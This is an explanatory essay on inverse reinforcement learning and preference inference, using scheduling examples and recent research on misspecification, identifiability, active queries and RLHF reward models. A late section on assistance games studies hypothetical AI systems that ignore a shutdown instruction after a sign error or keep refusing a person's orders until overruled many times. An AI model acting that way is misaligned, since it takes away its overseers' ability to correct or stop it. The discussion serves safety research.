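Even apparent mistakes can be read in two ways. In the workshop, the planner started C in 80 cases out of 100. The softmax choice model treats the other 20 as lapses. Economists use the same formula but, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, they assume that the person always chooses correctly and that the analyst sees only some of the information behind the choice. For example, A's customer may have telephoned on those 20 mornings. The fitted weight is the same under both readings, but software should always start C only if the 20 choices were lapses. If the planner had good reasons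 for them, always starting C would be wrong one morning in five.

### Ten now or fifteen later

Suppose a planner with a discount factor of 0.8 can take a job with a benefit of 10 now, or keep the machine free for one with a benefit of 15 in three periods. She values the later job at 15 × 0.8³, or 7.68, so she takes the first. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers from her choice that the later job's benefit is less than 10/0.9³, or about 13.7. It underestimates the benefit because it assumes she is more patient than she is.

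Both explanations fit as long as the delay is three periods. If it falls to one, she will wait, because 15 × 0.8 is 12, which is more than 10. The learner's estimate of the later job's value could be anywhere below 13.7, and with an estimate below 11.1 the software would still take the 10. Someone who already knows that the jobs are worth 10 and 15 to her can instead infer from her choice under the three-period delay that her discount factor is below about 0.87.

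A constant discount factor may also be the wrong model. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give a standard example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. People typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes, they sometimes take the $100. No constant factor γ explains this, because the comparison is between 100 and 110γ on both occasions. *Hyperbolic discounting* can explain it. One common form divides a benefit by 1 + $kd$, where $d$ is the delay and $k$ measures impatience.

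With $k$ = 0.2, the planner takes the 10 now, because the 15 is discounted to 15/1.6, or about 9.4. But if she draws up the plan twelve periods ahead, the two benefits are worth 2.9 and 3.75 to her, so she plans for the 15 and then switches to the 10 on the day. An archive of her plans and an archive of what the machine did would then support opposite conclusions about what she wants. Evans and colleagues built an IRL method for people who discount in roughly this way, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines how far such people's choices determine their rewards.

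### Looking only a few steps ahead

Short foresight differs from impatience, although the two can look alike. Discounting shrinks distant rewards gradually, while someone with short foresight works out the next few steps properly and guesses the rest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds short foresight into an IRL method. The method trains several simulated planners that share one reward function but add up its rewards over different numbers of steps, with a rough learned estimate for everything beyond. Another model sets how much weight each planner gets in each situation, since people may look less far ahead under time pressure, for example.

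They tested the method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. On maps and traffic scenarios left out of training, it predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. For the drivers, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%.

These substantial gains in prediction may not mean that we know more about what the people wanted. Kim and colleagues found that their reward function was consistent with the one from the standard method, and nobody knows the participants' true rewards. A mixture of several planners is also more flexible than a single one, which could account for some of the improvement. The estimated depth of planning did correlate with self-reported anxiety and impulsivity, so it probably measures something real about people.

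The largest published application of IRL, which estimated the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips, also works with short foresight. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that it improved route quality by 16% to 24%. According to Kim and colleagues, a planning horizon of ten steps predicted routes at least as well as an unlimited one. In robotics, *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers a demonstrator's intent as a short program of subgoals, ordering conventions and constraints, and tests each candidate program against a model of a planner with limited rationality. These tasks involve drivers, pedestrians and robots, whereas an operating-theatre planner has hours to think, and how far ahead she looks may depend on how likely the list is to change.

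### Which errors do little harm

No model of a planner will ever be perfect, so it matters which errors spoil the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify these errors for three common models. They assume unlimited data, so that the learner knows exactly how often the person takes each action, and apply two tests. The weaker test is whether the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger is whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

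| The learner assumes that the planner | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks a best action | None | None, and even correct data don't determine the ranking |
| Follows the softmax model at each decision | Any, if she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Follows the maximum-entropy model | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong level of randomness |

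Suppose schedule X is best, Y is nearly as good and Z is terrible. The planner picks X in 80% of weeks and otherwise picks Y or Z at random, 10% each. A softmax planner would pick Y far more often than Z, so a learner that assumes softmax correctly infers that X is best but wrongly rates Y and Z equally. The error does no harm while X is possible, but when it isn't, the learner has no reason to choose Y over Z.

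The maximum-entropy model tolerates less because it can give the highest probability to an action that isn't best. In the three-job workshop, if only hours late matter, B and C are equally good first jobs. With β = 1, the model gives B a 52% chance of going first and C a 29% chance, because two of the three best schedules begin with B. B would remain more likely even if the schedule that begins with C were slightly better than the two that begin with B.

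A planner who follows a rule of thumb may not meet the table's condition for softmax. Suppose the workshop's planner wants as few late jobs as possible but usually starts the job with the earliest deadline. At hour 2, with A due at hour 4 and C due at hour 6, she usually starts A, although starting C would leave only one job late. Her most frequent action is therefore not the best one for her objective, and the softmax fit makes her seem to like late jobs, as it did for the planner who wanted no customer to wait long.

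### Small errors in the discount factor and the transitions

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. This is a problem because, as Skalse and Abate (2023) note in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, people often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and can seldom establish afterwards which one the person used. In 2022 they presumed that a nearly correct value would give a similar reward function, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that this is not guaranteed.

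One measure of the distance between two reward functions runs from 0, when both rank all policies alike, to 1, when their rankings are opposite. Almost any two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. A learner that fits the behaviour perfectly can still end up about 0.5 from the true reward function if it assumes the wrong discount factor, however small the error.

An example adapted from theirs shows how. A workshop can ship a job at once, for a reward of 1, or polish it first, which brings nothing at that step and a reward of 1 when it ships. The planner's discount factor is 0.89, so polishing is worth 0.89 to her and she usually ships at once. The learner assumes 0.9. It has to find a reward $p$ for polishing and a reward $q$ for shipping afterwards that reproduce her choices, which requires

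$$p + 0.9\,q = 0.89.$$

One solution is $p$ = −0.01 and $q$ = 1, which is almost exactly right. Another is $p$ = 90.89 and $q$ = −100. If the workshop later plans with the correct factor of 0.89, the second solution's large values make polishing worth 90.89 − 0.89 × 100 = 1.89, so the software schedules everything for polishing.

A penalty on large rewards would rule out the absurd solution here. Skalse and Abate describe their analysis as a worst case and suggest that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of the problems. In an extreme example from their 2022 paper, only one kind of step can carry a reward. The discount factor then has no effect on which policies are best, so assuming the wrong value does no harm. The worst-case result seems most worrying for flexible reward functions such as neural networks, where huge rewards that cancel each other could go unnoticed.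 A weighted sum of hours late and overtime is much less able to produce such rewards, although it would still not distinguish impatience from placing a low value on later jobs.

Wrong transition probabilities cause similar trouble, as with the two charges for job B that agreed only at one jam rate. In a more extreme example from Skalse and Abate, two reward functions lead to the same behaviour on a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right may drift diagonally. On a grid that isn't slippery, one function rewards going right and the other rewards going left.

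In scheduling, the planner rather than the learner may be wrong about the transitions, such as how long a task takes. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes she knew how long the paper would take has to conclude that she didn't mind missing the deadline. One that explains her late nights by hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing at night, and an assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that she can write it again. The first learner would likewise infer that a planner who always allows two hours for a three-hour operation doesn't care about overruns.

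The 2024 paper also shows that small errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. A planner who starts C in 50.5% of cases appears to dislike late jobs slightly, and one who starts it in 49.5% appears to like them slightly. A hundred records are too few to distinguish the two. The reversal is harmless if she hardly cares either way, but not if she cares a great deal and chooses carelessly.

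A better model of how the planner makes choices is still useful. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments by Chan and colleagues with many models from behavioural psychology, in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate ones reduced them.

### Inferring the objective and the mistakes together

It is tempting to infer the choice model from the same records as the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that records alone can't separate the two, even if the learner knows exactly what the person does in every state. Suppose the workshop's planner always starts C at hour 2. At least three explanations fit:

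| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| As few late jobs as possible | She picks the best action for what she wants |
| As many late jobs as possible | She picks the worst action for what she wants |
| Nothing at all | She starts C whatever she wants |

Any reward function fits any behaviour if the learner pairs it with a way of choosing that ignores rewards. Watching the planner in other workshops would not remove this ambiguity, although it can resolve some of the ambiguity that remains when the choice model is correct. A planner who wants late jobs and always picks the worst action for that purpose would respond to new tooling exactly as a sensible planner who wants jobs finished on time does.

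Simplicity, as Armstrong and Mindermann measure it, does little to favour the explanation in the top row, although common sense says that it is simpler. Their measure is the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the way of choosing. Adding two minus signs, one to what she wants and one to how she chooses, turns a program for the sensible planner into one for the perverse planner, so the two programs are almost equally long. The planner who wants nothing needs only a program that reproduces her behaviour. Every other explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter.

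A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account of those people would need a number for each. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that this part of their argument is mostly qualitative and state it as a conjecture. Their result also depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language, which is an open problem. The argument from two minus signs doesn't need the conjecture. It is also more disturbing, because software that inferred the opposite of the planner's goals would try to make every job late.

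### What could separate them

People judge each other's aims and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. If we assume that an experienced planner mostly acts in ways that serve her aims, and would act differently if her aims changed, we can rule out both odd explanations in the table. These assumptions don't settle subtler questions, such as whether she goes by the earliest deadline out of habit or to keep the longest delay short.

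Other kinds of evidence can help with those. At Dow, a planner rejected the trade-off between gaps and low stock that the fitted weights implied. Her answer is also behaviour, and a planner could say the opposite of what she means, so it counts as evidence only if people usually answer honestly and know their own reasons. It is reasonable to assume that a colleague will be honest about stock levels. It is less certain that she knows her own reasons, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values.

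Tasks with a known objective avoid some of this difficulty. A hospital could give its planner practice lists and tell her that the only aim is to minimize late operations. Any systematic departure from the best list would then be a mistake, and the hospital could allow for the same mistake when it infers her objective from real lists.

### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested this approach and a second one on simulated people in 14 by 14 grids, where the researchers knew the true rewards. One simulated person planned perfectly, two used different versions of hyperbolic discounting, one looked only a short way ahead, one overestimated the chance that a move would have its most likely outcome, and one underestimated it. Six more planned in the same ways but with added softmax noise.

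The researchers trained a neural network to turn a grid and a reward function into behaviour, then searched for rewards that made the network reproduce what a person did. In one version, the network first learned from 7,000 grids with known rewards, and the researchers then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others. The other version had 8,000 grids and no known rewards. It assumed the person planned almost perfectly, so it began with a network trained on perfect planning and then adjusted the network and the rewards together. Both versions assumed the person planned the same way on every grid.

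The scores show how much true reward an ideal planner would collect by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum:

| How the learner models the person | Average of all 12 | Perfect planner | Perfect planner plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network that assumes softmax | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
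| Network that starts near perfect and adapts | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Exact calculation instead of a network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the biases helps, but that the benefit is small compared with the loss from using a network instead of an exact calculation. That is true for the perfect planner, where the exact calculation scored 98.1%. The exact calculation also scored at least 87% for the five biased people without noise, even though it modelled them wrongly. But it failed badly with several of the noisy people, and on average both learned models beat it. An exact calculation that allowed for the right amount of noise might have done better than either learned model, but Shah and colleagues did not report one.

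They also tried a version that had no known rewards and did not assume that people are nearly perfect planners. On grids with the walls moved, it predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves, more than any other method, but following its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The network had learned to reproduce the behaviour using almost meaningless rewards, much as Armstrong and Mindermann would expect. The exact calculation predicted only 25.7% of the moves, but following its rewards earned 98.1% of the maximum. A high prediction score is clearly no evidence that the inferred rewards are right. A low score is also less meaningful because several moves are often equally good.

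A hospital would find this approach hard to copy. The study used thousands of demonstrations, none of them from real people. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, a planner might optimize carefully on a practice list but fall back on her usual rule on a busy Monday.

### Telling a habit from a goal

When a single machine has all its jobs waiting, doing them in order of deadline keeps the longest delay as short as possible. We therefore can't tell from the records whether the planner follows this rule out of habit or is trying to minimize the longest delay. To find out, we have to find or create conditions in which the rule no longer minimizes that delay, and see whether the planner still follows it.

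Suppose job D takes 2 hours and is due at hour 3, and job E takes 2 hours and is due at hour 5. Starting D first finishes both on time, so following the rule also serves the goal. Then the workshop switches to a varnish that has to dry for 3 hours after E leaves the machine. If D still goes first, E is ready at hour 7, two hours late. If E goes first, it is ready on time at hour 5 and D is one hour late. Starting with E now serves the goal better, but a planner following the rule would still start with D.

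If she switches to E, she was probably pursuing the goal all along. If she keeps starting D, the rule may be a habit, but she may also not know how long the varnish takes to dry, or she may care more about D's customer. Telling her the drying time rules out ignorance. Giving D's customer the varnished job on another day, with the same times and deadlines, tests for favouritism, because a planner who favours that customer would then break the rule. Watching her for several weeks also helps, because she may take a while to notice that a habit is no longer useful.

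A rule that the planner keeps after seeing its consequences may be more than a habit. Suppose an 8-hour job arrives just before a 1-hour job, and the planner serves customers in order of arrival. The first customer waits 8 hours and the second waits 9. If she did the short job first, the first customer would wait 9 hours and the second only 1. If she sees these figures and still keeps to the order of arrival, she may think that jumping the queue is unfair, in which case the order of arrival belongs in her objective.

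## Checking an inferred objective before acting on it

An inferred reward function should pass several tests before software uses it to write schedules. One is to watch whether the planner drops a rule once it stops serving her goal. The easiest tests need only the archive. Others need a change in the workplace or some of the planner's time, so a hospital should run them before she retires.

### Predicting decisions left out of the fit

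The usual test is to fit the reward function to part of the archive and predict the rest, as Dixit and colleagues did with 20 of Dow's 70 plans. A bad score means that the reward function's form, the state or the choice model is wrong, but a good score is weaker evidence that the inferred objective is correct than it may seem.

Easy decisions can inflate the score. If nine decisions in ten have an obvious answer, software that gets those right and tosses a coin for the tenth is still right 95% of the time. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) infer what people want from assistive robots. They sort their test comparisons into four groups by the difference in reward between the two options, then balance the groups so that the easy comparisons don't dominate. They could do this because they simulated their users and knew the true rewards.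 A hospital wouldn't know them, so it would have to sort by the inferred difference.

The bigger problem is that software can predict well by copying, as Shah and colleagues' network did with almost meaningless rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define losses that make the difference exact. Let $J^{x}(r;p)$ be the total reward that policy $x$ can expect under reward function $r$ and transition probabilities $p$. The loss for imitating the planner's policy π is

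$$\left|J^{\pi}(r;p) - J^{x}(r;p)\right|,$$

while the loss for planning in a changed workshop with transition probabilities $p'$ is

$$\max_{x'} J^{x'}(r;p') - J^{x}(r;p').$$

If $x$ is an exact copy of π, the imitation loss is zero for every reward function $r$, so successful imitation does not narrow down $r$. The planning loss, however, depends on which reward function is hers.

A faulty model can still make perfect predictions. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a person always picks the better of two actions, but the software's model treats both as the same action. The software predicts every choice correctly and then carries out the worse action itself. The same could happen at the hospital if its archive recorded only "postponed", whether the planner moved a patient to tomorrow or to next month. Software could predict every postponement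 correctly and still move all of those patients to next month.

### Predicting decisions after a change

A harder test is to fit the reward function to records from before some change and predict the decisions made after it. The new tooling for job A is a suitable change, since the copying software and the reward function predict different jobs after it. The best changes affect what is possible or how long it takes, such as a closed theatre or a faster machine. A new bonus scheme is less suitable because it may change what the planner wants. Fifteen years of operating lists probably cover several usable changes.

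An inferred reward function can be distinguished from a model that only copies the planner's past choices by looking at decisions where their predictions differ. Suppose there are 12 such decisions, and the planner's choice matches the reward function's prediction in 10. If both predictions were equally likely to be right each time, the reward function would match at least 10 choices about 2% of the time. That is decent evidence against pure copying, although the perverse planner described by Armstrong and Mindermann, which minimizes the negative of the reward function, would make the same choices and pass this test too.

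### Using every weight that fits

In the earlier example of inverse optimization, every weight on shortage from 0.5 to 0.8 explained the planner's choice. Suppose next month she can choose between two plans:

| Plan | Shortage | Cycle deviation | Cost at w = 0.5 | Cost at w = 2/3 | Cost at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| V | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

U costs $6-3w$ and V costs $2+3w$, so V is better when $w$ is below 2/3 and U is better when it is above. The range of weights that fits the records includes values on both sides of 2/3, so the records can't show which plan is better, and someone should ask the planner. Software that kept only the middle of that range, 0.65, would choose V, with a cost of 3.95 against 4.05 for U, and give no warning that a slightly higher weight reverses the choice.

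The ambiguity is harmless if the same plan is best for every $w$ in the range. Two given plans are easy to compare because the difference in their costs is linear in $w$, so only the ends of the range need checking. The cost of U is 1 higher than that of V at one end and 0.8 lower at the other, so which of the two is better depends on $w$.

If the planner is away and the plan can't wait, Lazzati and Metelli recommend the choice whose worst loss is smallest:

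$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\,\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r,x),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions that fit and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true one. Choosing U could cost 1 more than necessary and choosing V could cost 0.8 more, so V is the safer choice. Now add a compromise plan with a shortage of 4 and a deviation of 4. It costs 4 whatever the weight is, which is at most 0.5 more than the best plan, so it becomes the robust choice. No weight makes it better than both U and V, so software that picked one fitting weight would have no reason to prefer it.

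Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this with a simulated traveller, Alice, who values three kinds of object along a road. Their algorithm has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, given six pieces of evidence (demonstrations and comparisons). The true difference is 0.39. The reward functions that fit the evidence give values from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.2, with a guarantee that the error is at most 0.82. A method that chose an arbitrary reward function from those that fit could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The midpoint was close here, but the range includes zero, so the evidence doesn't establish which way Alice prefers to steer. This is useful to know before acting, and most methods don't report it.

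The guarantee holds only if the true reward function is in the set. If her objective isn't a weighted sum, a set of weighted sums won't contain it, even if the set includes every choice of weights that fits.

### Looking for history in the errors

A model can be right on average and still leave out something the planner remembers. Suppose a fitted model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance that the planner will postpone their operation, and she postpones 60, exactly as predicted. But 40 of the 200 have already had one postponement. The model predicts that she will postpone 12 of those, and she postpones 2, which would happen by chance about once in ten thousand times. Among the other 160, she postpones 58 instead of the predicted 48, so the two errors cancel in the total.

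Splitting the model's errors by past events is better than splitting the raw decisions, because the model has already accounted for urgency, operation length and everything else in the reward. In the raw decisions, the planner might seem to favour patients with an earlier postponement only because their conditions had become more urgent. But a flexible model can hide the effect of past events. If patients with earlier postponements also tend to be older, the fit may give age too much weight, and most of the errors will disappear even though the state still omits the postponements.

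### Asking the planner

People find it difficult to state their preferences directly, according to *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026). In most of the methods it reviews, people instead compare two solutions or pick the best of several. The planner may not know what weight she puts on shortage, but she can probably say whether she prefers U or V. If she picks U, her weight is between 2/3 and 0.8, and if she picks V, it is between 0.5 and 2/3.

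*Active* methods choose the question whose answer should be most informative. The usual measure is

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\right],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If all weights from 0.5 to 0.8 are equally likely and she makes no mistakes, she picks V with probability 5/9, and her answer gives 0.99 bits of a possible 1. Asking her to compare plans P and Q from the earlier example would give nothing, since every weight in the range already favours P or leaves a tie at the very end.

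A question can also narrow the range of possible weights without helping with the decision. If the hospital's candidate plans swap rank at a weight of 0.55, a question that splits the range at 2/3 may leave the decision open. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) addresses this problem in medicine. Clinicians compare pairs of patient outcomes, and the method picks the pair expected to give the most information about the quantity that the treatment decision depends on, averaged over the patients it will affect.

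Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, present a method for asking a person about the preferences that their demonstrations conveyed poorly. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may reliably avoid the laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug gets to people. The method keeps what the robot learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about people, and assumes that irrelevant objects have weights near zero. It then selects the most informative questions, which therefore focus on people. In simulation, the reward learned after five questions scored 13.0% higher on average than the one learned with standard active learning.

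They also tried telling people which feature to focus on. In a study with 12 participants, this improved the learned reward and made the questions easier to answer. In the simulations, though, performance with one badly taught feature rose at first and then fell, because focused answers contain no information about how to balance that feature against the others. Likewise, a planner asked to think only about shortage will pick U over V, because 3 is less than 5, whatever her weight is. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the rest, which is what the robot needed to learn.

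Asking the planner to choose between U and V can narrow the range of weights, but it can't show that weights are the wrong way to model her objective, because some weight in the range fits either answer. An open-ended question can show this, as when Dow's planner rejected a trade-off that the fitted weights implied.

### Ten choices and a confident mistake

The planner from the earlier example minimizes the larger of hours late and hours of overtime. The learner considers only two objectives, each a weighted sum of those hours to be minimized. One gives lateness a weight of 3 and overtime a weight of 1, and the other reverses the weights. The learner assumes the softmax choice model with β = 0.2 and gives the two objectives equal prior probability.

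| Objective | (5, 6) | (3, 9) | (9, 3) | (6, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (3, 1) | 21 | 18 | 30 | 23 |
| Weights (1, 3) | 23 | 30 | 18 | 21 |
| Larger of the two | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 |

Ten times, the planner has to choose between 5 hours late with 6 of overtime and 3 hours late with 9 of overtime. She always takes (5, 6), because 6 is less than 9. Under weights (3, 1) that plan costs 3 more, so the model gives her choice a probability of $1/(1+e^{0.6})$, or 0.354. Under weights (1, 3) it costs 7 less, and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1.4})$, or 0.802. The odds after ten choices are

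$$\left(\frac{0.802}{0.354}\right)^{10} \approx 3{,}500 \text{ to } 1$$

in favour of (1, 3). Then a new choice comes up, between (9, 3) and (6, 5). The learner prefers (9, 3), at a cost of 18 against 21. The planner wants (6, 5). The weights that the learner has all but ruled out would have made the right choice.

The learner tracked its uncertainty throughout and updated it correctly, but this did not expose the error. Held-out choices of the same kind would not have exposed it either, because the favoured weights predict them all. More such choices would only make the learner more confident. Economists call the value that a misspecified model settles on *pseudo-true*, and *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) notes that it often differs from the quantity of interest.

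### Systems that defer to people

Some researchers hope to make AI systems safe by keeping them uncertain about what people want. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI system work towards the same objective, but only the person knows what it is. The system learns about it from what the person does and says. While it is unsure, it has a reason to ask before acting and to let people overrule it or switch it off, because their instructions are evidence about the objective.

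Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that, in a simple setting, a system that infers a person's preferences from their orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It does better when the person makes mistakes that it can correct. The proof assumes that the system's model of the person is right.

A typical definition of an assistance game fixes much of that model in advance. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the reward depends on the present state, the two parties' actions and a parameter θ from a set of possible goals. The system is uncertain only about θ in this formula. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that being unsure which utility function someone has is different from being unsure whether a utility function is the right way to represent what they want.

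Suppose the scheduling software plays an assistance game with the planner after her ten choices. It assigns a probability of about 0.03% to (3, 1) being right, and if (3, 1) is right, (6, 5) is better by 7. Asking her first therefore seems to improve the result by only about 0.002 on average, so almost any penalty for interrupting her is enough to stop it asking. Each time she overrules it, the odds against (3, 1) fall by a factor of about 2.3, so she has to overrule it nine times before it chooses (6, 5) itself.

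A learner that assumes the wrong form for the objective may also never follow some orders. Milli and colleagues give an example in which no weights make the ordered action the best one, so the system does not follow the order no matter how often a person repeats it. Likewise, in the earlier example, no weights make schedule Y, with 6 hours late and 6 of overtime, the best choice when X, Z and W are also available.

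Carey shows how a programming error can defeat an off switch. In his example, an AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 if an unknown parameter θ is 0, or −50 if θ is 1. A programmer's sign error turns the −50 into +54. The risky action now looks better under both values of θ, so nothing the system learns about θ can change its choice, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. Hard-coding obedience to shutdown instructions helps in this example, unless the system can avoid situations in which people can give them. Carey wants shutdown to depend on a small module that programmers can verify separately. In scheduling software, the planner's veto would then take effect regardless of the learned objective.

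### Can the learner notice that nothing fits?

Several of the results above come from proponents of assistance games. One remedy is to have the robot consider more possible objectives. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out some of the features the person cared about obeyed less than it should and sometimes did worse than a purely obedient robot. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features obeyed more and still did better than a purely obedient one.

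In the ten-choice example, the true objective, the larger of the two numbers, is missing from the set of possibilities. If it is added with the same β, (1, 3) still leads it by about 9 to 1 after the ten choices, because (1, 3) puts the two plans 7 apart instead of 3 and so gives the observed choice a higher probability. If the planner then chooses (6, 5) over (9, 3) ten times, the true objective leads by about 46 to 1. A wider set of possibilities needs more varied choices to be useful, and someone still has to think of the right objective or use a form flexible enough to include it.

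Another remedy is to test whether any of the candidate objectives fits the person's choices. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey unconditionally for the first ten orders. For each order, the robot works out what it would have done after learning from that order alone. If it has the right features, its answer should nearly always match the order. Frequent mismatches suggest that features are missing, in which case the robot keeps obeying. This worked in their simulations. The test would catch an order for schedule Y, but it would miss the problem in the planner's twenty choices, because each choice taken alone fits one or the other of the two sets of weights.

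In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues infer the objective together with β, which measures how closely the person's actions fit it. If a person keeps pushing a robot's arm towards the table and the robot has no feature for distance to the table, the pushes look random under every objective it considers. The inferred β is then low for all of them, which is a sign that the assumed form of the objective is wrong.

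This test gives false reassurance after the first ten choices, because weights (1, 3) explain all ten and a larger β always explains them better. Once the ten choices of (6, 5) are added, the best β for either set of weights is only about 0.15, and the fitted model makes the choices just four times as likely as coin tosses would. The planner looks almost random although she never made a mistake, so this time the test works. A learner that kept β at 0.2 would have returned to even odds between two wrong answers. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong form can be mistaken for slight noise, especially when the learner considers many possible objectives, and that detecting it may take much more input.

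Uncertainty about the weights seems better than false certainty, but it is not a substitute for a veto. Any method that learns what people want can assume the wrong form for their objective, so this problem is not specific to uncertainty. A system with weights fixed at (1, 3) would never change its conclusion, while the uncertain system does after being overruled nine times.

### Comparing whole outcomes

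Developers of language models usually learn a reward from comparisons instead of demonstrations. People read two responses to a prompt and say which is better, and the developers use these judgments to fit a *reward model* that scores responses. In the basic version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes, the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response together. The probability of preferring one response follows the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which is the same as the softmax choice model when there are two options.

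A reward model that scores a whole outcome doesn't need the Markov assumption, because its score doesn't have to be a sum of rewards for separate steps. For Kim and Lee's two nights, it could give 1 to the two rosters where each works one night and 0 to the two where one person works both. Separate rewards for each shift can't add up to those scores. Likewise, a language model's reward model can penalize a response for contradicting its own first sentence.

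Comparing whole plans does not by itself let the software represent preferences that depend on earlier steps. Lazzati and Metelli consider comparisons between complete sequences of events, or trajectories, but still model people's judgments as a sum of rewards per step. Merker and colleagues also add up features over the steps. With either formula, the software cannot represent a manager's answers about Kim and Lee's rosters, however many times she compares them, unless the state or the features include who worked the night before.

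Park and Collins score whole outcomes. Their reward is a smooth function of totals measured over a trial, such as the energy a person used, and a Gaussian process lets those totals interact. Given enough comparisons, this could represent the larger of lateness and overtime fairly well. But someone still has to choose which totals to measure, and the method has so far been tested only on simulated users.

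Comparing whole plans also has limits. If the manager compares next week's rosters, the reward model can account for anything in those rosters, but not for who worked last Christmas unless that information is included. Similarly, a chatbot's reward model can't account for something that happened in an earlier conversation if that conversation isn't in the prompt. The planner's ten choices of (5, 6) over (3, 9) were already comparisons of whole plans, but the learner still went wrong because of its formula and because the choices were all alike.

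Learning from comparisons still assumes that each outcome has a single value and that people's answers differ from it only by chance. When several people answer, a single reward model also treats their disagreements as noise, although they may want different things. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that choose whom to ask as well as what to ask, favouring people whose expertise should help most. For a ward's rosters, asking the manager rather than the nurses could change the objective the software learns.
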